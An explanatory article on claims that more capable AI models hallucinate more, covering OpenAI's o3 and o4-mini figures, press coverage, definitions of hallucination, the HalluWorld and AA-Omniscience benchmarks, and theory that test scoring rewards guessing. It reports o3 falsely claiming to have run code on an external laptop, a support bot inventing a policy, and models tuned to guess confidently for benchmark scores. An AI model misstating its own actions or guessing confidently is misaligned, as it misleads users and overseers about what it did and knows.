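# Whether more capable AI systems hallucinate more, and what intelligence means for a language model

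## The claim that smarter AI makes more things up

Since the spring of 2025, journalists and commentators have often written that artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots such as ChatGPT make more things up as they become more intelligent. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Their claim comes largely from one table that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2025, but it has since become much broader than what the table covers.

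A chatbot uses a language model, a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable values) that learns to predict the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, a program adjusts the values so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from this stage. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) gives the capital of Peru as an easy case, because so many pages name Lima that a model reproduces the fact reliably. Models are less reliable on subjects where the text is sparse, contradictory or poor.

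A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training uses example answers, human ratings or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Reasoning models go through further post-training, in which developers reward them for solving problems and they learn by trial and error to write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, while its GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, from about the same time, answer directly.

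In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that contained everyday examples of hallucination. *Why AI is still making things up* (Axios, 2025) reports that the list named real authors, but some of the books did not exist. The invented titles are hallucinations because the list presented them as real books.

### The figures of April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 with a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and risks. For the card, OpenAI (2025) tested the models on two sets of questions meant to draw out hallucinations. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions on many subjects. On PersonQA, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1, the earlier reasoning model.

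Most later coverage reported those three numbers without the accuracy figures beside them. o3 answered 59% of the PersonQA questions correctly and o1 47%, so the newer model gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI explained this by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". It had expected o4-mini (36% correct) to do poorly, because smaller models have less knowledge about the world and hallucinate more. It did not give an underlying cause, saying only that more research was needed.

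The numbers fit this explanation reasonably well. If both rates are shares of all questions asked, o1 left about 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 about 8%. With those 29 points of extra answers, o3 had a net gain of 12 points in correct answers and 17 points in wrong ones. An answer from o3 was therefore somewhat less likely to be true than one from o1 (roughly 64% against 75%).

The choice of o1 as the baseline also matters a good deal, because o3 had a lower hallucination rate on PersonQA than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's rate was 52% in the GPT-4.5 system card, which OpenAI (2025) had published two months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gave SimpleQA results for the same period, and TechSpot reported a PersonQA rate for o3-mini, the small reasoning model that preceded o4-mini. The table collects the published figures.

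| Model | Type | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucination rate | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | answers directly | 28% | 52% | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | answers directly | 78% | 19% | 62.5% | 37.1% |
| o1 | reasoning | 55% (February), 47% (April) | 20% (February), 16% (April) | 47% | 44% |
| o3-mini | reasoning, small | not reported | 14.8% | 15% | 80.3% |
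| o3 | reasoning | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | reasoning, small | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

The hallucination rate more than tripled from o3-mini to o4-mini on PersonQA but hardly changed on SimpleQA. It doubled from o1 to o3 on PersonQA and rose by seven points on SimpleQA. The sharp increase reported in the news was therefore mostly on PersonQA. The figures for o1 also changed between February and April. OpenAI noted that its comparison values came from the latest versions of its live models and could differ from those at launch. A gap of a few points between two models probably deserves little weight.

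Nobody outside OpenAI could investigate much further. The programmer Simon Willison wrote within days that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no more details about PersonQA. Willison (2025), in *21st April 2025*, found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but was not sure it justified the dozens of headlines it had already produced.

### From "more powerful" to "smarter"

Early coverage in Futurism also described tests by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in which o3 often hallucinated when writing code. When users questioned the results, o3 generated justifications for them, including, in some cases, the false statement that it had run the computation on an external MacBook Pro. Neither PersonQA nor SimpleQA covers false statements about the model's own actions.

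The story reached a wide public on 5 May 2025, when the New York Times published *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (Metz and Weise, 2025), which combined the OpenAI figures with other cases. The Star also ran the full text under licence as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The article opens with a support bot at Cursor, a programming tool, that told several customers they could no longer use the program on more than one computer. Some of them cancelled their accounts before the chief executive explained that the company had no such policy. Metz and Weise mainly argued that companies had been reducing errors for more than two years, but that the new reasoning systems had reversed this trend, becoming better at mathematics and less reliable on facts.

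Besides OpenAI's own tests, they cited figures from Vectara, a company that builds AI tools for businesses. Since late 2023, Vectara has asked chatbots to summarise news articles and tracked how often the summaries include invented information. The Star reported that early rates ranged from 3% to 27%. OpenAI and Google then reduced theirs to 1% or 2%, while Anthropic's stayed at around 4%. Rates rose again with reasoning models, to 6.8% for o3 and 14.3% for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is better evidence for a general change than the PersonQA table, because an outside party tested models from several developers on the same task.

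OpenAI accepted the measurements but disputed the general conclusion. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told the reporters that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates it had seen in o3 and o4-mini.

The Times had written that AI systems were becoming more powerful, but the wording changed as other outlets took up the story. Within days, the engineers' association IEEE ran much of the same text on its ComSoc blog, *Sources*, under a headline that described AI as getting "smarter". Tangermann went further in *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem*, writing "the Smarter Its AI Gets, the More It's Hallucinating". He also wrote that the problem was growing as models became bigger, although OpenAI had written in the card that smaller models hallucinate more. The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* described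 only the change over time, and it included OpenAI's reply.

Coverage of one figure was especially misleading. The Times mentioned that hallucination rates for newer systems had reached 79% on one test, and IEEE ComSoc gave a range of 33% to 79% for OpenAI's latest models. The 79% is o4-mini's result on SimpleQA. Because o4-mini is the smaller of the two models and answered only 20% of those questions correctly, its result is poor evidence that intelligence is to blame.

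Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, disagreed in June. He told Axios that a reasoning model will hallucinate more because it guesses repeatedly until it reaches a satisfactory answer, taking "more swings at the plate". This resembles OpenAI's account, except that Sanders was talking about guesses made during the model's reasoning, while OpenAI was talking about claims in general. Both accounts are consistent with a user of o3 seeing more false statements than a user of o1.

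By the following year, the coverage had shifted towards reports of improvement. OpenAI wrote in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that its newer model GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations. In February 2026, the press release for the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed hallucinations among the failures that "have become less common", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that errors might be rarer but had become harder to notice. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that language models no longer hallucinate. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasted his claim with a new test on which even the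 best systems still produced false material in a large share of cases.

### A trend, a cause or a necessity

The claim that smarter AI hallucinates more can mean at least three things: that hallucination has increased as models have advanced, that the advances caused the increase, or that hallucination is unavoidable. All three appear in Live Science's *AI hallucinates more frequently as it gets more advanced*. The headline describes the trend, and the text suggests that o3's gains in accurate information led to more hallucination. The article also quotes Sohrob Kazerounian, a researcher at the company Vectra AI, who calls hallucination "a feature, not a bug", which points toward the third meaning. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

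The trend claim is that newer models hallucinate at higher rates than older ones. Testing it requires running the same test, under the same rules, on a long series of releases from several developers. Comparing two models from one company cannot show whether a higher rate is a trend or a single bad release. The answer can also depend on which older model is the baseline, as it does when o3 is compared with GPT-4o or with o1. The kind of test matters at least as much. o3's hallucination rate was 6.8% on Vectara's summaries, 33% on PersonQA and 51% on SimpleQA, so a model's rate means little unless the task is specified.

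The causal claim is that making a system more capable, meaning better at performing tasks, makes it hallucinate more often. Hallucination could rise alongside capability without capability being the cause. o3 may differ from o1 in its training data, its rewards and its readiness to answer, and comparing the two finished products cannot separate the effects of these differences. Comparisons that change one thing at a time would be more informative, such as small and large models from one family, the same model before and after reasoning training, or the same model with short and long reasoning.

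The errors could come from the method used to produce a capability rather than from the capability itself. TechSpot reported that Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested that the reinforcement learning behind the o-series may amplify problems that earlier post-training had reduced. If he is right, another route to the same skills might not bring the same errors. OpenAI had also linked hallucination to training method, writing in the GPT-4.5 system card that more pretraining lowers hallucination rates. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 agrees with that claim on both tests, but it is a single comparison, and OpenAI was presenting its own product.

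The strongest claim is the necessity claim, that intelligence itself brings hallucination with it, whatever the system's design. Rising hallucination rates would do little to establish this. That would take an argument that holds for any intelligent system, and one clear case of a highly intelligent system that almost never hallucinates would refute it.

Much of the expert opinion that writers cite for this claim is about whether hallucination can be eliminated. Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, told the Times that AI systems "will always hallucinate". The linguist Emily Bender had said in Fortune (2023) that the problem "isn't fixable", because the technology does not match the uses that companies propose for it. Both may be right, but if all language models hallucinate, including weak ones, that is no reason to expect stronger ones to hallucinate more.

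Kazerounian came closer to an argument about intelligence. He told Live Science that a model that could only repeat its training text could not write new code or describe a protein that nobody had studied. That seems correct, but it ties intelligence to hallucination only if the word "hallucination" is used very broadly. He quoted a colleague who calls everything a language model produces a hallucination, some of which happens to be true. By that definition every model hallucinates 100% of the time, so the rate cannot rise. In the ordinary sense of the word, the argument is incomplete, because a system can produce something new without presenting a falsehood as fact. For example, song lyrics in the style of two musicians are invented but not hallucinated, unlike a made-up court case in a legal brief.

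### Which sense of "smarter"

Nobody in the 2025 coverage defined intelligence, which is a further problem for the necessity claim and partly one for the causal claim. Which model counts as smarter can depend on the definition. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, OpenAI called pretraining and reasoning "two axes of intelligence" and described GPT-4.5 as "innately smarter" than o1 and o3-mini. But on mathematics competition problems from 2024, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%. On a test of graduate-level science, the scores were 71.4% and 79.7%. GPT-4.5 was ahead on a test of general knowledge in many languages, by 85.1% to 81.1%.

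Whether the smarter model hallucinated more depends on what "smarter" means and on the benchmark. On SimpleQA, the model that knows more had a hallucination rate of 37.1%, while o3-mini, which solves harder mathematics, had a rate of 80.3%. On PersonQA, o3-mini had the slightly lower rate, 14.8% against 19%.

Other definitions of intelligence would change the question. Some people count knowing the limits of one's knowledge as part of intelligence. For them, a model that presents guesses as facts is to that extent less intelligent, and the necessity claim fails by definition. Someone who measures intelligence by test scores alone can still ask whether models with higher scores make more false statements, but the answer will depend partly on whether the tests reward lucky guesses. If intelligence means understanding the world or acting toward goals, one first has to find out whether a chatbot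 does either.

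## What a hallucination is and how its rate is counted

Whether hallucination is increasing depends partly on what testers count as a hallucination. The usual definition is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The output must contain a claim that can be true or false, the claim must fail against some standard of truth or evidence, and the model must assert it. If the year is wrong, "It happened in 1912" is a hallucination, but "It may have happened in 1912" is harder to judge because the hedge changes the claim.

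Fiction that a user requests does not meet the last condition. If a novelist asks for an imaginary town of 4,000 people, a model that describes one is not asserting that the town exists. A liar thinks a statement is false and wants the listener to accept it. The definition of a hallucination does not involve belief or intention, so a false sentence from a chatbot could in principle be both a hallucination and a lie. Deciding whether it is also a lie would take evidence about the model's internal states, which question-and-answer tests do not provide.

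Whether an outdated answer counts as an error depends on whether it is checked against the model's training text or against current facts. A model whose training text ends before an election may name the previous office-holder. Testers normally mark this answer wrong, even though it agrees with the training text and is not a fabrication.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to separate from hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a wrong picture of the world from a poor choice made with a correct picture. In its example, an agent (a program in which a language model takes actions) is told to press "Submit" on a payment page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. An agent that reports clicking "Submit" has hallucinated a button, while one that describes both buttons correctly and then clicks "Cancel" has only made a bad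 decision.

Tests of short factual questions mostly don't make this distinction. A wrong date may be an invention, a confusion of two similar events or an error copied from a web page, but the grader marks it wrong in each case, so the hallucination rates from these tests are rates of wrong answers.

### Contradicting a document or inventing a fact

The word "hallucination" came into language research through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. In work on summarising, as Liu and colleagues recount, it came to cover anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be confirmed from it. The meaning later widened to include false statements about the world, with no source document involved.

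If an article says a company missed analysts' expectations and a summary of it says the company beat them, the summary contradicts the article, whatever the company really earned. A chatbot that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hasn't contradicted a document, but it is wrong, because Jon Fosse won.

The same output can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a summary adds a true fact from the model's memory, it is accurate but unfaithful to the article. Repeating an error from the article makes a summary faithful but false. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination, while one who studies how models answer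 general questions might call it correct.

### HalluWorld and its reference worlds

Liu and colleagues want every test to state its standard in three parts. The reference world is whatever determines the truth for that test, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. The view is the part of that world the model can see. The conflict policy specifies which source to follow when sources disagree. Given these, a truth function labels each claim in an output true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

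This definition is narrower than the usual one, because an unsupported claim may be classed as unknown rather than as a hallucination. If a model gives a population for Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film, nothing in the reference world confirms or refutes the figure.

The formal rule also does not quite fit part of their argument. They say an uncertain model that has learned to sound confident makes an incentive error rather than a hallucination, but under the formal rule any false claim is a hallucination, whatever its cause. The formal rule is the one testers can apply, since they can check outputs more easily than beliefs.

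In May 2026 the group published a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that puts the definition to work. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, used three settings in which the right answer is known by construction:

- Grid games: 839 questions on 33 levels of rooms, doors, fire and water.
- Chess: 350 questions on positions from real puzzles, which the researchers played on with random legal moves so that the models could not rely on remembered games.
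- Terminal sessions: 529 questions about long records of an AI agent typing commands on a computer, drawn from 110 software tasks.

The questions test whether a model can report visible information, recall earlier observations, predict the effect of an action, identify when the evidence is insufficient to determine the answer, or do several of these at once. Chess has no "cannot determine" questions because the position is always fully specified. The table gives overall hallucination rates for some of the models.

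| Model | Grid games | Chess | Terminal sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

The best models rarely misread what they were shown. In the grid games, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of the reading questions but on 25.3% of those about the effects of actions. In the terminal sessions, it gave a definite answer to 23.1% of the questions where it should have said that the evidence was insufficient, but its error rate on every other kind of question was below 3%. Text in the environment could also mislead models. On one grid level, Opus 4.6 was wrong more often with an accurate notice board in view (42.0%) than without one (28.4%).

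Reasoning had mixed effects. Switching it on raised Opus 4.6's error rate for predicted effects in the grid games from 20.1% to 25.2%, but lowered its overall error rate in chess from 33.3% to 24.7%. In the terminal sessions, reasoning models did better than standard models, but they could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 256 for standard models. Liu and colleagues warn that the results therefore probably overstate the difference in ability.

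HalluWorld shows where errors arise much better than a single rate does, because the researchers control what each model can see. But if a model wrongly predicts which squares will flood, many people would call that a reasoning error, not a hallucination. HalluWorld's overall rates count such errors together with invented observations.

### The dispute over the word

Many critics think "hallucination" is the wrong word because it suggests that a chatbot perceives something that is not there. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* argues that a language model perceives nothing. On this view, the metaphor makes a predictable engineering failure sound mysterious and shifts blame from developers to the machine. The article also says that models have no built-in way to say "I don't know", which is hard to reconcile with tests in which many models abstain.

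One of the replacements it proposes is "model confabulation". In psychology, a person who confabulates fills a gap in memory with plausible material, without intending to deceive. The word therefore implies that the model has something like a memory with gaps in it, but not that it is dishonest. The term describes an invented book title quite well, but it fits less well with how models work, because a model produces true and false answers by the same process of predicting text.

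In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued for replacing the term "hallucination" with "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argued that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.

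"ChatGPT is bullshit" classifies the chatbot's output as soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The paper treats the charge of hard bullshit as more controversial because it depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions.

Their account, like the view that everything a model produces is a hallucination, covers true answers as well as false ones, so it cannot help measure a trend. Their argument is also more convincing for a model that only continues text than for one that developers have rewarded for correct answers, although such rewards do not prove any concern for truth. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues only that a model can bullshit, by answering a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth, and that it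 need not do so if it has suitable guardrails.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because they think these mental metaphors don't help people understand factual errors. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, prefers memorable names for specific kinds of bad output over a blanket moral judgement. "Hallucination" is still the usual label on benchmarks, and people can use it there without believing that a model perceives things. Testers can count false answers the same way whichever of these names they use.

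### The AA-Omniscience test

One of the most detailed counts comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question needs a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

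The models work "closed-book", without documents or web search. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Ordinary users rarely add such instructions, so a model may behave differently in everyday use.

A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose it because, of the models they tried, its grades agreed best with those of human graders. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

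In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a minor update to the grading of several evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, and reported slightly higher scores overall. In October, it released version 1.1, which dropped questions so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most scores fell, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the new question set rather than to worse models. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

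Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions (600 at launch, according to its *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), so developers might be able to train on them. There is little sign that they have so far. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of only 0.2 points.

### Five measures and one example

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions. Suppose models A and B each face 100 questions and neither gives any partially correct answers. A gets 40 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40. B gets 80 right and 14 wrong and abstains on 6.

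| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 40% | 80% |
| Share of wrong answers | i / (c + p + i + a) | 20% | 14% |
| Wrong answers among those attempted | i / (c + p + i) | 33% | 15% |
| AA hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 33% | 70% |
| AA net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 20 | 66 |

B is better on four of the five measures, but its AA hallucination rate is more than twice as high as A's. The AA rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A gave wrong answers to 20 of its 60 such questions, and B to 14 of its 20. (A's two values of 33% match only because it also attempted 60 questions.) B gives fewer false answers overall, but when it does not answer correctly, it is more likely than A to have given a false answer instead of declining to answer.

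Even that last statement needs care, because the two models missed different sets of questions. The more questions a model can answer, the harder the ones it misses, and this selection effect can create a gap between two models' rates even when they behave the same way. Suppose A also missed all 20 of the questions B missed and, like B, answered 14 of them wrongly and abstained on 6. On the other 40 questions A missed, which B answered correctly, A gave 6 wrong answers and abstained on 34. The models then behave identically on the questions neither can answer, but their AA hallucination rates are still 33% and 70%. A fairer comparison of how readily they guess would use only the questions both missed.

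The effect can also go the other way. If the hardest questions are so obscure that a model easily detects that it lacks the answers, it may abstain more often on them, and its AA rate will fall as it learns more.

When a test drops saturated questions, the AA rate should change much less than accuracy or the share of wrong answers. If a tester removes 20 questions that B had answered correctly, B's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and its share of wrong answers rises from 14% to 17.5%, although B has not changed. Its AA hallucination rate is still 70%, because the formula leaves out correct answers.

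The net score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Answering therefore raises a model's score on average only when the model has more than an even chance of being right. Other weights are possible, and a hospital might well want a much larger penalty for errors. A model that abstained on everything would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of AA-Omniscience.

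OpenAI's published "hallucination rates" on SimpleQA are shares of all questions, so they are not comparable with AA hallucination rates. If the PersonQA figures are also shares of all questions, the choice of formula does not explain the difference between o1 and o3, because o3 is also worse than o1 on the AA rate (80% against 30%) and on the net score (26 against 31).

The measure of intelligence can cause a similar problem if it includes the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as combining tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the index gives a 10% weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the rate of not hallucinating. A model that guesses less therefore scores as slightly more intelligent,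 and comparisons of the index with hallucination rates have to allow for this overlap.

### Why different tests rank the same models differently

A summarising test supplies all the facts, so a model needs to read carefully and add nothing. Broad knowledge helps little and may lead a model to add true details that the document does not contain. On a closed-book test, which supplies no facts, the result depends on what the model has stored and when it abstains. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore improve at summarising while getting worse at factual questions.

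In a long conversation, a model also has to keep track of what has changed and which earlier statements still hold. Its own replies become part of the text it works from, so an early error can lead to later ones. A test with a single question and answer cannot detect these errors.

The chess questions in HalluWorld show that a model can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-mini made fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when reading a position from the board (7.3% against 10.7%). When the board was hidden and the models had to follow a long series of moves, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 75.0% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 8.3%. Each model answered only about fifty of these memory questions, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

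## Why language models state falsehoods: the statistics of training and the scoring of tests

Some hallucinations repeat errors from the training text. But a model can also state falsehoods after training on text with no errors, and most of the theory of hallucination is about why. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Pretraining produces models that fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses, and later training does not stop the guessing because the tests that developers use to compare models reward it. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which released an earlier version as a preprint in September 2025.

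### Generating statements and classifying them

The first part of the argument compares producing only valid statements with telling valid statements from false ones. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so it can also serve as a classifier that labels high-probability statements valid and low-probability ones false. If it classifies badly, it must also generate falsehoods.

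Take a set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest false, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates is false. In the classification task, half of the examples come from the same source as the training text and half are false texts picked at random. The model classifies a text as valid if it assigns that text a probability above 1 divided by the number of false texts. Its misclassification rate is the share of examples it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

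error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of false texts) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the language it learned from.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is a false text above the threshold. If there are E false texts, each one above the threshold adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/E, which is more than twice as much. The second is a valid text below the threshold. If such texts make up a share m of real language, they add m/2 to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model also places about m of its own probability below the threshold. The valid texts there receive very little of it, because there are few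 of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must fall on false texts.

A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible dates, of which 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, and so classifies every date as false. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the examples, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

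A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never uses, so its δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only for models that are at least roughly calibrated.

Pretraining tends to produce models that are calibrated in this sense. It penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually came next. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty, so training would still have an easy improvement to make. In its preprint, OpenAI points to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration in this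 sense is a weak condition, because a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without any knowledge of the language.

Classification can fail for different reasons, and a better model could fix only some of them. Sometimes the model is a poor fit for a pattern that exists. When OpenAI's researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. The reasoning model R1, from the same company, spelled the word out and found the single D. Birthdays, however, follow no pattern that a better model could learn.

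### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, a statistical method gives a minimum error rate. Alan Turing devised the method to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 bird sightings are of species that the observer has seen only once, the next sighting has about a 5% chance of being a new species.

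Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this Good-Turing estimate to language models. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post saying who had a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. They assumed that training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that there is no way to tell which unseen claims are more likely to be true. Under these conditions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If half of the lunch posts in the training data state facts that appear only once, at least about half of the lunch posts that the model generates should be false.

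That theorem covered models generating text without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to training text that includes abstentions. They call the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer the singleton rate. For N training examples about birthdays, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

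Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. The second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so a calibrated model errs on at least 18% of birthday questions. The usual summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, omits these corrections, which can be large for small samples. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the lower bound would be below 8%.

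A model can memorise the birthdays of people who appear once, so its errors need not be about them. The singleton rate estimates how often a question will be about someone who does not appear at all. The model could answer those questions with "I don't know", but a purely pretrained model abstains about as often as people do in its training text, and obituaries rarely describe a date of birth as unknown. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. For unseen people, it abstains as often as people do in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate in the example would be at most about 20.1%, so calibration does not force a rate much above the singleton rate.

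The theory sets no such minimum for facts that appear many times, such as country capitals, or for arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Invented references to books and articles were among the best-known early hallucinations, even though real references should be fairly safe from error because authors and indexes repeat them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, which would make these errors more like miscounting the letters in a word than guessing an unknown birthday.

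Experiments have given the theory some support. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) varied the share of facts that appear once in the training data and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with it. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, and this halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Both results are what one would expect from the inequality, though the simulated facts were much simpler than ordinary text.

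### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to limit this training, because most tests count an abstention as a failure. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365.

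"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Tuning a model to these tests would probably make it guess.

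A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs L points, an answer earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points. The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The AA net score uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%. A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

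OpenAI illustrated the problem with SimpleQA results for o4-mini and a small version of GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | small GPT-5 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
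| Rerun, plain questions | small GPT-5 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | small GPT-5 | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than the small GPT-5 model on both tests with plain questions, but it also gives roughly three to four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, the small GPT-5 model was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from being less able to answer correctly.

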